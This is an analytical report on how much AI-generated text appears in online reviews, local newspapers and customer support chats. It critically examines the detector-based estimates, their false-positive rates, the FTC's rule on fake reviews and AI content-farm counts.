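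If the labels still worked this way in 2023 and 2024, the unverified group included both satisfied customers whom firms had invited manually and people who came to Trustpilot on their own, often to complain. If firms sent fewer manual invitations in a given week, unverified reviews would become more negative even if none were fake. Firms have no obvious reason to send fewer invitations just after OpenAI releases a model, but with only four releases, a few unusual weeks could affect the result.

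### Chatbot users and API prices

People can write reviews in ChatGPT without paying for the API, so API price cuts don't affect them, but new models can. According to OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024), the release of GPT-4o gave free ChatGPT users more capabilities. The different responses to releases and price cuts could therefore have come from ChatGPT users, many of whom may have been sincere customers.

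Some fakers may also use tools built by other companies, such as Rytr. An API price cut helps them only if the tool runs on OpenAI's models and its maker passes on the saving.

The cost of generating fake reviews was already negligible before OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4o's output in August 2024. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, or about 45 tokens, so the cut reduced the cost of generating 1,000 such reviews from about 68 cents to 45 cents, not counting the prompts. Some Amazon sellers had been paying a commission of about six dollars for a single review. Lerman and colleagues found no detectable effect from price cuts and conclude that fakers care more about what a model can do than about its price. But it would be surprising if a saving of 23 cents per thousand reviews had changed anyone's behaviour, so the null result doesn't show whether fakers were using the API.

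### Other events in the same weeks

Seven-day windows exclude most of a year's events, but each still contains plenty of other news. According to CDOTrends' *OpenAI Launches New GPT-4o Model For Free*, GPT-4o came out a day before a conference at which Google announced its own cost-effective model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. This makes it harder to attribute the effect to OpenAI specifically, but not to AI in general.

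Events unrelated to AI are a bigger problem. On 19 July 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world, giving stranded passengers good reason to leave one-star reviews. Late parcels may have had a similar effect in the week before Christmas. The control removes the effect of such events only if they affect verified and unverified reviews equally, but angry customers who write without being invited appear only among the unverified. The July release had the weakest effect of the four, so the CrowdStrike failure can't explain the whole result, but other unrelated events could easily fall inside a window too.

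The standard errors don't fully account for this, because Lerman and colleagues allow for a company's reviews to be related, but not for an event that angers customers of thousands of companies in the same week. Treating each date as a single observation is safer. When they analysed the dates separately, the average rating of unverified reviews fell relative to verified ones on eight of the ten dates, including all four releases. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more falls would occur by chance about one time in 18. This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than the paper's significance tests imply. Running the same regression on many ordinary weeks would show how often a change of this size appears when OpenAI has announced nothing.

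### Filtering and the missing five-star reviews

The one-star share can rise without any new one-star reviews if five-star reviews disappear. The changes in the two shares give some indication of whether one-star reviews were added or five-star reviews disappeared. The table starts from the paper's earlier averages of 26.4% one-star and 62.8% five-star reviews.

| | Change in one-star share (points) | Change in five-star share (points) |
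|---|---|---|
| Observed | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| 4.6 more one-star reviews per 1,000 | +0.34 | −0.29 |
| 12.7 fewer five-star reviews per 1,000 | +0.34 | −0.48 |

The observed changes are closer to those in the bottom row, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out the row above it. The review counts don't resolve this uncertainty, because a fall of 1.3% would be as hard to detect as a rise of 0.46%.

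Trustpilot's filter is one possible reason for a fall in visible five-star reviews. It may catch self-praise more often than attacks, but to cause a fall it would also have to start removing reviews it would previously have kept. TechInformed reports that Trustpilot uses generative AI to find fakes, so a better model might in principle improve the filter as well as the fakes.

Lerman and colleagues consider a change in filtering less likely. They argue that platforms probably react more slowly than fakers, and that a stricter filter would not mainly affect the smallest and largest companies for just a few days. The argument about speed is reasonable. Trustpilot's automatic removals increased between 2023 and 2024, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because a gradual change would not produce a dip just after each release. The argument about company size depends on a pattern that the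 data barely support.

### Attacks on rivals or angry customers

Even if AI did produce more one-star reviews, rivals may not have written them. Lerman and colleagues favor the explanation that rivals did. They argue that an attack is harder to trace than self-praise, because any competitor could have written it. Earlier research also found that bad reviews affect sales more than good ones. Finally, a convincing complaint needs more detail than generic praise, so a better model helps more with attacks.

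But a better model would also help real customers complain. Someone whose plumber left a puddle might not bother to write a review, but might well post one that ChatGPT wrote. That review would be unverified, negative and AI-generated, yet it would report something that happened. Such complaints would fit the ratings and the stronger response to releases just as well as attacks do. They would fit the bursts less well, since unhappy customers have no reason to coordinate, but the evidence for bursts is weak.

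The hotel study suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Angry customers should complain about a plumber whether or not he has competitors, while attacks should be more common where a rival could win his customers. If, after a release, unverified ratings fell more for plumbers with several competitors nearby than for the only plumber in town, attacks would be the more likely cause.

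## How much AI text is in online reviews

Published estimates of the share of online reviews that are AI text range from about 1% to 10%, and most are near 3%. They all come from detectors, which flag AI text in sincere reviews as well as fake ones. The newest estimate dates from July 2025, and people have since moved on to models that write differently.

### Four estimates side by side

The July 2025 figure comes from Spero, the chief executive of Pangram Labs. He ran the company's detector on 30,000 "front-page" reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products, and it labelled 909 of the reviews (3%) as AI-generated with high confidence. Pangram sells this detector, so it benefits when people worry about AI reviews.

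The Transparency Company, a technology company and watchdog group that uses software to find fake reviews, has a similar interest. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, the company analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It was highly confident that 2.3 million of them, or 3.2%, were partly or entirely AI-generated. It also judged that about 10 million, or nearly 14%, were likely to be fake. Even if all the AI-generated reviews it found were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the likely fakes.

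Academics produced the other two estimates. In *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, Loke and GC trained a classifier on 1,500 old Amazon reviews and 1,500 that GPT-3.5 wrote by continuing the first 20 words of real reviews. The classifier labelled 9.8% of 1,200 newer Amazon reviews as AI-generated. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same examples, labelled 7.6% to 9.2%. In their discussion, they describe the result as 10% of products having AI reviews, but they measured the share of reviews.

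*Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) used another company's detector, ZeroGPT, on reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers chose restaurants in San Francisco and camera products on Amazon because they expected those customers to try ChatGPT early. Theirs is the only one of the four estimates with a published pre-ChatGPT control.

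| | Reviews | Period | Minimum length | What the detector counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues, Yelp | 79,233 | January 2022 to August 2023 | Enough text for ZeroGPT, which excluded 23.3% | Text very likely to involve AI | 1.5% before ChatGPT, about 2.5% in summer 2023 |
| Knight and colleagues, Amazon | 124,513 | Mostly 2018 to 2023 | Enough text for ZeroGPT | Text very likely to involve AI | 3% before ChatGPT, about 6% afterwards |
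| Loke and GC, Amazon | 1,200 | December 2022 to July 2023 | None reported | Text resembling GPT-3.5's | 9.8% |
| Transparency Company, via ABC News | 73 million | Not reported | Not reported | Partly or entirely AI-generated text | 3.2% |
| Spero, Amazon | 30,000 | Not reported (published July 2025) | Not reported | AI-generated text, with high confidence | 3.0% |

Nearly all the reviews ZeroGPT flagged from before ChatGPT's release must be false positives, so only the later increase in Knight and colleagues' figures is evidence of AI text. They estimate that increase at 0.7 percentage points on Yelp and 1.9 on Amazon, averaged over the months after the release. Calculating the prevalence of AI reviews from it requires knowing what share of posted AI reviews ZeroGPT catches, which nobody knows. If it catches 90%, the prevalence was 0.8% on Yelp and 2.2% on Amazon; if it catches half, the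 prevalence was 1.4% and 4.0%. These estimates cover ChatGPT's first year, when far fewer people used it than do now.

### Why the figures differ

Loke and GC's 10% estimate is probably too high. In their tests, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.7% of human reviews, but those reviews came from the same old collection as its training examples, which averaged 144 words. The newer reviews averaged 59 words. If the classifier wrongly flagged 7% of human reviews this short, the 9.8% flag rate would mean that only about 3% of the newer reviews were machine-generated. They could have checked for this problem by running the classifier on equally short reviews from 2021.

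Loke and GC compared their result with two consumer tools, Fakespot and ReviewMeta, which rated 33% and 23% of the same reviews as deceptive. They found it reassuring that their figure was lower, since those tools also count fakes written by people. But an estimate of 1% or 20% would also have been lower, so the comparison is weak evidence that theirs is accurate.

The choice of products may also have raised the figure, because the products came from categories that earlier research had associated with fake reviews. The paper gives the number of products as 12 in one place and 128 in another. If it was 12, with 100 reviews each, one product with only AI reviews would account for eight of the ten percentage points.

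Taken at face value, the two Amazon figures would mean that the share of AI reviews fell from 10% in 2023 to 3% in 2025, while chatbot use grew enormously. Better filtering by Amazon could have caused some decline, and best-sellers may attract fewer AI reviews than other products. But a simpler explanation is that the 2023 study had a high false-positive rate.

Spero's 3% is more plausible, but he doesn't report an error rate for it. In Jabarian and Imas's independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human Amazon reviews, and 1.9% of those under 50 words. Assuming a sensitivity of 98%, the prevalence behind Spero's figure would be 2.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 1.2% with a rate of 1.9%. If he counted only the most confident verdicts, he may have had almost no false positives but would also have missed more AI text. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of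 80%, the prevalence would be 3.7%.

It is also unclear which reviews Spero sampled. His total works out at 60 per product, whereas Knight and colleagues took at most ten from each product's first page. Whatever "front page" means here, Amazon chose to show these reviews prominently. Spero told ABC News that some AI-generated reviews had risen to the top because they were so detailed, so the share among all Amazon reviews could well be lower.

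The main unknown in the Transparency Company's figure is the age of the reviews. The company said AI-generated reviews began to appear in large numbers in mid-2023. If half of the 73 million reviews were older than ChatGPT, AI text would make up about 6.3% of the rest. The company also counted reviews that are only partly AI-generated, so the figure's close match with Spero's 3% is at least partly a coincidence.

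### What happens to short reviews

Reviews are often too short for a detector to judge. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, but the Trustpilot reviews that Lerman and colleagues collected average 33. With that average, at most two-thirds of the reviews can be long enough, and the real share is probably much smaller. It would be 22% if review lengths followed an exponential distribution, a simple model for quantities with many small values and a few large ones.

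Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, 220 of them with at least 50 words, and a perfect detector finds AI text in 22 of those. A researcher who silently drops the other 780 reviews will report that 10% of reviews are AI text. The true figure depends on the reviews she dropped:

| AI text among the 780 short reviews | AI text among all 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 10% |
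| 20% | 17.8% |

The upper rows are more likely, because few people need a chatbot to write a review as short as "Great service, thanks". Knight and colleagues found that ZeroGPT flagged few of the shortest reviews it could score, although detectors also miss more AI text in short passages.

Chatbots can make the distortion worse by lengthening reviews. Suppose customers wrote all 1,000 reviews themselves, again with 220 of at least 50 words. If 30 of the customers who wrote short reviews had a chatbot write long ones instead, those reviews would become long enough for the detector to score. AI text would then make up 30 of the 250 reviews it can score, or 12%, but only 3% of all reviews.

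Excluding short reviews has a smaller effect on Yelp, because restaurant reviews there are longer. The ones that Knight and colleagues scored average 109 words. They dropped 23.3% of reviews, and if none of those contained AI text, the increase of 0.7 points shrinks to about 0.5 points of all reviews. Spero and the Transparency Company may also have excluded short reviews, but they don't report a minimum length, so readers can't correct their figures in the same way.

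Researchers also tend to train review detectors on long texts. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach built a collection of nearly 79,000 AI-generated reviews in the style of Google Maps, each meant to be 100 to 300 words long. A detector trained on them scored 99.98% on similar reviews, on a measure that combines missed AI text and false alarms, but did worse on a benchmark of other kinds of text. The 99.98% score is little evidence of how well the detector would work on much shorter reviews, such as a thirty-word review of a plumber.

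### Who posts AI reviews, and with what ratings

In Spero's sample, AI reviews were more favourable than human ones. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the others. Lerman and colleagues cite earlier work by Gambetti and Han that also found higher ratings in AI-generated reviews. Those reviews were more common at businesses with fewer visitors and tended to come from people with little history on the site.

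Knight and colleagues, however, found similar ratings among flagged and unflagged reviews on both Yelp and Amazon. Detector errors could explain much of this disagreement. ZeroGPT flagged 1,683 of the Yelp reviews, or 2.1%. With a false-positive rate of 1.5%, about 70% of those flags would be wrong. Suppose that AI reviews gave five stars 74% of the time and human reviews 59%, as in Spero's sample. A flagged group that was 70% human would then contain 63.5% five-star reviews. The 15-point gap would shrink to less than five points, which is easy to miss when comparing two charts.

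Trustpilot ratings dropped slightly after OpenAI's releases. This is consistent with Spero, because a site could get a few extra one-star reviews even if most of its AI reviews are positive.

There is less evidence about who the reviewers are. Spero told ABC News that many AI-generated reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn an "Elite" badge, which Yelp gives to prolific and well-regarded reviewers. Some may just want the badge's invitations to events. But Kay Dean, a former federal criminal investigator who runs a group called Fake Review Watch, said fraudsters also want the badge because it makes their profiles look more realistic. Accounts seeking the badge would post often, unlike the accounts with little history in Gambetti and Han's study.

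### Honest AI reviews and Yelp's prompts

Review sites disagree on whether customers may use AI. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text, so even an accurate review breaks its rules if it was written with AI. A detector's count on Amazon therefore includes an unknown number of reviews that the site allows, such as those by customers who asked a chatbot to correct their English.

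Some sites also offer writing aids. In April 2023, Yelp began showing the topics "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" to people writing restaurant reviews, with a checkmark appearing beside each topic once they had covered it. The software uses AI to recognise the topics but does not write any text, so a review written with it still counts as human text under this report's definitions.

*AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) studied the effect of these prompts using 1.56 million reviews of 46,190 restaurants in seven US cities. It compared changes in reviews during 2023 with changes during 2022. With the prompts, reviews became 4.8% longer and covered service and ambiance more often, but they were harder to read, and people wrote 2.5% fewer reviews.

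This makes old reviews a less reliable control. If people now write longer reviews that cover a standard list of topics, a detector's false-positive rate on those reviews may differ from its rate on reviews from 2022. The extra length can also bring a review up to Open Pangram's 50-word minimum, since a 4.8% increase turns a 48-word review into one of 50 words.

The prompts could have affected Knight and colleagues' results, because San Francisco was one of the seven cities and their data run until August 2023. But the prompts can't explain the whole increase, because the flag rate on Yelp peaked at about 3.5% in March, a month before they appeared, and then fell.

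### What the FTC's rule bans

Spero writes that posting AI-generated reviews is illegal under US federal law. This is wrong. The FTC published its rule on reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. As the law firm Mintz (2024) explains, the rule has no requirements specific to AI, though it applies to AI-generated reviews as it does to any others. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces the full text, which bans businesses from:

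- writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or service, or what their experience was;
- buying such reviews of their own products or services, or obtaining them from staff or staff members' close relatives, if they knew or should have known that the reviews were false;
- offering payment or other rewards for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative;
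- publishing reviews by their own officers or managers, or testimonials by other insiders, that hide the connection, with some exceptions;
- presenting a review site that they control as independent;
- using threats to suppress bad reviews, or hiding bad reviews while claiming to show all or most of them;
- buying or selling fake followers, views and similar signs of popularity, if they knew or should have known that these were fake.

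According to FTC staff, the rule's provisions on what reviews say apply only to businesses, including people who sell fake reviews for a living, so an ordinary customer who reviews a repair that never happened isn't liable under them. The rule covers false accounts of what happened but not insincere opinions, so it doesn't apply to someone whose only false claim is that they like a product.

Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but the FTC was slow to use the rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies without naming them. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement they marketed as making children taller. The FTC accused them of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones.

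In May, the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had advertised nonexistent local repair firms and posted five-star reviews of them. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule, and that Minnesota filed a similar suit. National Law Review's account of the two cases does not mention AI-written reviews.

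The FTC has since made allegations about reviews in two broader cases. In October 2026, Newsroom America reported that the agency had accused Digital Forensics Corporation, which sells help to victims of sextortion, of fraud that included deceptive reviews. Newsroom America also reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, suppressed negative reviews. These cases don't necessarily rest on the 2024 rule, because the older FTC Act also covers deceptive reviews.

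The FTC's case against Rytr did concern AI-written reviews, but it began before the rule took effect. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in the same month that it sent the ten warning letters. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls such a withdrawal exceptionally rare.

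## How much AI text is in local news

Newspaper articles are easier for detectors to classify than reviews because most run to several hundred words. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, most of them local or regional. The articles were published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, which usually means it attributed some passages to a model and others to a person. If the labels are right, about one article in eleven contained AI text.

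The researchers started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those they could reach that had an active RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles. This left out three-quarters of the list, as well as print-only papers. Papers without a working feed may have less money and fewer staff, but it is unclear whether that would lead them to use more or less AI.

### Which papers and topics

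The percentages below are shares of articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated or mixed.

| Grouped by | High shares | Low shares |
|---|---|---|
| Print circulation | Below 100,000: 9.3% | Above 100,000: 1.7% |
| Owner | Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media: over 15% each | Hearst and Nash Holdings: under 1% each |
| Topic | Weather: 27.7%; science and technology: 16.1%; health: 11.7% | War and conflict: 4.3%; crime and justice: 5.2%; religion: 5.3% |
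| State (English articles only) | Maryland: 16.5%; Alabama: 13.9%; Tennessee: 13.6% | New Hampshire: 2.9%; Massachusetts: 3.4% |
| Language | Other than English: 31.0% | English: 8.0% |

Boone has newspapers and other publications in 91 communities in the southeast (Pachal, 2025, *The impact of AI on local journalism*), so its use of AI may partly explain the high figures for southern states. Pangram flagged 68% of Boone's science and technology articles and 56% of its lifestyle articles.

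The evidence for a gap between large and small papers is limited. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019, count only printed copies, and cover 55% of the articles and about half the papers. Only 24 of those papers have a circulation of 100,000 or more. When every paper counts equally, the average share of AI text is 8.5% for the smaller papers and 5.0% for the larger ones, and the medians are 2.9% and 1.8%. The smaller papers' average is well above their median because a minority of them publish a great deal of AI text. The two averages differ significantly (p = 0.032), but a test based on ranks, which a few extreme papers can't sway, shows no significant difference (p = 0.634). Russell and colleagues call this modest evidence that smaller papers use more AI on average.

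Counting articles instead of newspapers widens the gap because it gives more weight to newspapers that publish a lot, and some prolific national newspapers had very little AI text. Pangram flagged 0.7% of about 10,000 news articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It flagged 4.6% of their opinion pieces, and most of those flagged were by guest contributors.

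Pangram flagged a higher share of articles about weather than about any other topic. A weather report that a model writes from official data is very different from an invented news story, but leaving weather out would lower the overall share only from 9.1% to 9.0%, because it accounts for less than 1% of all articles and about 390 of the 17,059 flagged ones. Templated reports on other subjects could have a larger effect. For example, sport makes up 11% of the collection, and Pangram flagged 38% of CherryRoad's sports articles.

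### Whether the flags are right

The study's co-authors include Spero and Emi of Pangram Labs, so the company has an interest in the result. But an independent test by Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human news texts. In the study's own pre-ChatGPT control, Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) published in the three national papers before December 2022.

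Opinion pieces in national papers are an imperfect stand-in for small-town news. But even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written local articles, ten times the rate in the control, the prevalence would still be about 8%.

The researchers also collected 20,132 articles, dating back to before ChatGPT, by ten reporters at smaller papers who each had at least three articles flagged in summer 2025. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT, then 16% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Because these reporters were chosen for their flagged articles, their results don't show how fast the average reporter took up AI, but the old articles make it unlikely that Pangram was simply reacting to their usual style.

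To check Pangram's labels, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 490 of the first group, but it labelled 108 of the second group human. The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences in how the detectors treat mixed text. That explanation fits poorly with the test's design, which excluded articles Pangram had labelled mixed and counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI.

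Across the whole collection, using GPTZero's labels instead of Pangram's would remove about 1.1 percentage points from the AI-generated share and add about 1.8 points from articles that Pangram labeled human. Changing detectors would therefore affect the national estimate much less than it could affect the label on a particular article.

The high share in other languages could be a side effect of machine translation. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles, 100 with each label, into 12 languages and ran Pangram on the translations. After translation, Pangram missed AI text more often than it falsely flagged human text. In Spanish, the language of about 80% of the non-English articles, it flagged 4 of the 100 human articles and missed 32 of the 200 it had flagged in English.

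Translation alone therefore can't explain a share of 31%. But in the same test, Pangram labeled nearly all machine translations of human articles as human, even though text translated by a model counts as AI-assisted. If Spanish-language papers translate many articles by machine, their true share of AI text could be well above 31%.

### What a model did to a flagged article

Russell and colleagues say they can't tell from a mixed label whether a model polished a few paragraphs or wrote most of the story. They also put Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" verdicts in the mixed group, so it includes some articles with uncertain results, which may not combine human and AI writing.

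The AI text may also have come from outside the newsroom. Pangram flagged a quotation in a *Calexico Chronicle* article that it judged human-written. The quotation, about a grant for shade and greenery on school campuses, had probably reached the reporter as a written statement. Among articles with a quotation long enough to test, Pangram flagged at least one quotation in 3.4% of those it judged human-written and in 24% of those with AI text. Small papers also republish press releases from local businesses, as Pachal points out, and by 2024 about a quarter of the text on one press release service was AI-generated.

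Most flagged articles don't seem to be entirely made up. Of those with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% had at least one that Pangram classified as human-written, which suggests that many were based on real interviews or statements. The test didn't cover shorter quotations, which are easier to make up unnoticed.

### Disclosure

Readers rarely learn that an article contains AI text. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. They also searched the newspapers' websites and found public AI policies at 14 of them, of which 12 allowed AI and two prohibited it.

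Pangram Labs' *Is AI Writing the News?* reports that the few disclosures of AI use in an earlier audit of 100 articles were all in weather forecasts, air-quality alerts and similar reports. *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes a disclosure from PennLive, an Advance Publications site in Pennsylvania, saying that generative AI produced the first draft of a weather story, which staff then reviewed and edited. Pangram flagged 81% of Advance's weather articles, so its results seem consistent with the publisher's disclosure in this case.

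A newspaper that runs a flagged article without disclosing AI use isn't necessarily hiding something. Some of the 200 articles had mixed labels, and few people would expect a notice because a reporter had a chatbot tidy up a paragraph. Sometimes the editors don't know that AI was used. Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026) describes how the *Mississippi Free Press*, a nonprofit news site, unknowingly ran an AI-generated article by an outside contributor in April 2026. An editor became suspicious only when the invoice arrived under a different name.

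### Errors in AI-generated articles

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human ones, a ratio of 8.2. With samples this small, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 20.

Some of the errors are typical of language models. In a *Suncoast News* report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript. An *Advocate-Messenger* article on the paper's own history said it prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week. The *LA Sentinel* article said that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, when the true figure is 19%, but that error may be the speaker's, because the claim appears in what looks like a quotation.

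It is also hard to know how much of the difference is due to AI. AI-generated articles come disproportionately from certain newspapers, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes. A fairer comparison would match articles from the same newspaper on the same topic. The study also doesn't report whether the fact-checkers knew Pangram's label for each article. If they did, they could have searched harder for errors in the ones labelled AI-generated.

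Pachal argues that AI copy can serve readers of local papers well if a person has checked it. The 41% figure suggests that this check often fails or never happens. Even so, most of the inaccurate articles were probably not AI-generated. If the same error rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and 8,500 human ones would contain an error. The second number is very rough because it is based on five articles.

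### Since summer 2025

The 9.1% describes the summer of 2025, and nobody has published a newer national share. The researchers have since added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored everything with Pangram 3.3, according to the log of their public dashboard (AI News Audit, *Updates*, 2026). Re-scoring the old articles prevents a change of detector from looking like a change in newspapers, but the detector may still miss more of the text from newer models. The researchers have made the news data public, so others can repeat the analysis with another company's detector.

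Publishers' accounts suggest that the share has risen. CJR's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026) reports that the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* and its website now use "AI rewrite specialists", which relieve some reporters of almost all their writing. In 2025, USA Today Co., the country's largest newspaper publisher, began using AI to create content for several local sites in the Boston suburbs.

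### Outlets that only look local

A sample of established newspapers misses most of the outlets that look local but have no newsroom. The study did include at least one, the *Argonaut*, whose articles were all AI-generated and published under the names of reporters who don't seem to exist.

The *South Florida Standard* called itself an independent, locally owned news publication until the news outlet Florida Trib and a podcast from the radio station KCRW found that all its writers were fake. It then shut down, as Harrison Dupré reports in *An Entire "Local Newspaper" Just Shut Down*. In June 2026 a site called The Editorial published a detailed story about a media startup that had killed 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama. BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) explains that the story was AI-generated and untrue. Several people had sent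 the story to the BirminghamWatch writer, and many more had shared it on social media.

Newsletters can spread even more widely because they cost little to produce. Good Daily, which one man ran from New York City, published AI-generated newsletters for 355 American towns and cities. Nieman Lab's original investigation, quoted by the Colorado radio station KUNC (2025), found the same seven testimonials on hundreds of the newsletters. A larger company, 6AM City, later bought the network. According to the media writer Owens, the company can now start a daily newsletter in a town of 20,000 people for pennies a day without immediately hiring an editor.

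Patch, an established local news company, announced its AI newsletters publicly and had activated them in 14,000 communities by March 2026, CJR reports. They had nearly a million subscribers, or about 70 per community. The newsletters mostly collect links, event listings and posts from the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, so much of their content may be text that people wrote and software selected. The software also makes mistakes a local editor probably wouldn't make, and readers complain several times a week that an item is about the wrong Springfield.

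Some outlets that pose as local news aren't known to use AI. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), published by NPR in October, describes several such sites. One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites. Their articles don't belong in a count of AI text without evidence of who or what wrote them.

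### Why a count of known sites is a floor

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps the best-known count. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis et al., *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). NewsGuard counts a site only if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-generated content without clearly disclosing it and looks as though people write it. There must also be strong evidence that nobody properly checks the articles. Most of these sites cover general news, business or celebrities, but NewsGuard (2026) links 358 of them to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

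NewsGuard's count leaves out every site it hasn't found, and there may be many. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports on an investigator who has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. He may use a looser definition, but this is five times NewsGuard's total for all 16 languages. Good Daily is a rare case where the true number is known, because its founder confirmed it. Deck (2025), the reporter who exposed the network, at first logged only 337 of its 355 newsletters, even though they shared a brand and he knew what to look for. Sites with nothing obvious in common are much harder to find.

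NewsGuard's count can grow faster than the number of sites. NewsGuard says its total more than doubled in a year and now rises by 300 to 500 a month. If it had exactly doubled, the average would have been about 125 a month, so the pace seems to have picked up. But NewsGuard had also begun using Pangram to find sites, and better searching would speed up the count even if nobody created new sites. The total is also cumulative and may include sites that have since closed, so it is a minimum for how many have existed, not for how many are online today.

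Turning NewsGuard's count of 3,006 sites into a share would require knowing how many news sites exist and applying the same test to sites nobody suspects. Even then, the share of sites could differ greatly from the share of articles or readers. The count also can't be added to the 9.1% figure, which is a share of newspaper articles.

Two independent lists of fake local sites could at least give an estimate of the total. Suppose one researcher finds 300 sites in a state and another finds 200, with 60 on both lists. The second researcher has found 20% of the first one's sites. If her 200 sites are also 20% of all the fake local sites in the state, there are about 1,000. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations when they can't catch every animal. Here it would probably underestimate the total, because the easiest sites to find would tend to appear on both lists.

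## How much AI text is in customer support chats and complaints

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much customer support text is AI text. Researchers can download reviews and news articles, but usually only the customer and the firm can see a support chat. The best figures come from two companies that opened their records to researchers, and those figures cover only particular tools in particular months. Written complaints are easier to study because a US regulator publishes them.

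### Why chats are hard to measure

Even with the transcripts, a researcher would struggle to tell which messages AI wrote, because support messages are short and detectors are unreliable on short texts. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 2.56 million chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Agents sent about 12 messages per chat, averaging 16 Chinese characters each, while customers' messages averaged nine characters.

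Joining an agent's messages together gives a longer text, but one with several sources. Taobao's agents could type a reply, choose one from a library of standard responses, send an AI suggestion with one click, or edit the suggestion first. For example, an agent might send this reply about a late parcel: "Sorry for the delay. Your parcel left our warehouse on Tuesday. I'll ask the courier to ring you." The first sentence could be a standard response, the second could be an AI suggestion, and the agent could have typed the third.

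Automated text is not always AI text. A chatbot that follows fixed rules may send only sentences that people wrote. A count of chats with "bots" would include that chatbot's chats but miss those in which a human agent sends a model's suggestions under their own name.

### Audits from outside

No published audit seems to have contacted a broad sample of firms and recorded who or what writes the replies. The closest is the Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), a British study in which mystery shoppers made 190 enquiries to ten banks and lenders. It separates chatbots from live chats with a person, but its purpose was to compare service quality. FIN, a financial news site, reports that 59% of the customers who used a chatbot found it unhelpful.

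Ten firms are too few for a national estimate. A shopper in a live chat also can't see whether the agent is typing or clicking on suggestions.

*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) finds that the number of websites using certain chatbot plugins has grown almost linearly since January 2023. However, only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers checked had a chatbot that answered. Even a working chatbot may get few questions, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how much text chatbots write.

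### Records from inside two companies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells business software. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore, and 1,636 agents used it in 1.2 million chats. The two later studies are both from Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system there that ran whole chats under a human agent's supervision.

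| Where and when | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, from late 2020 | AI suggestions that agents followed | 38% |
| Taobao, January to February 2024 | Chats in which agents with an AI assistant used a suggestion | 21.5% |
| Taobao, August 2024 | Chats standard enough for the AI system to run | 5.8% |
| Taobao, August 2024 | Chats run by the AI system that it finished without a person | 35% |

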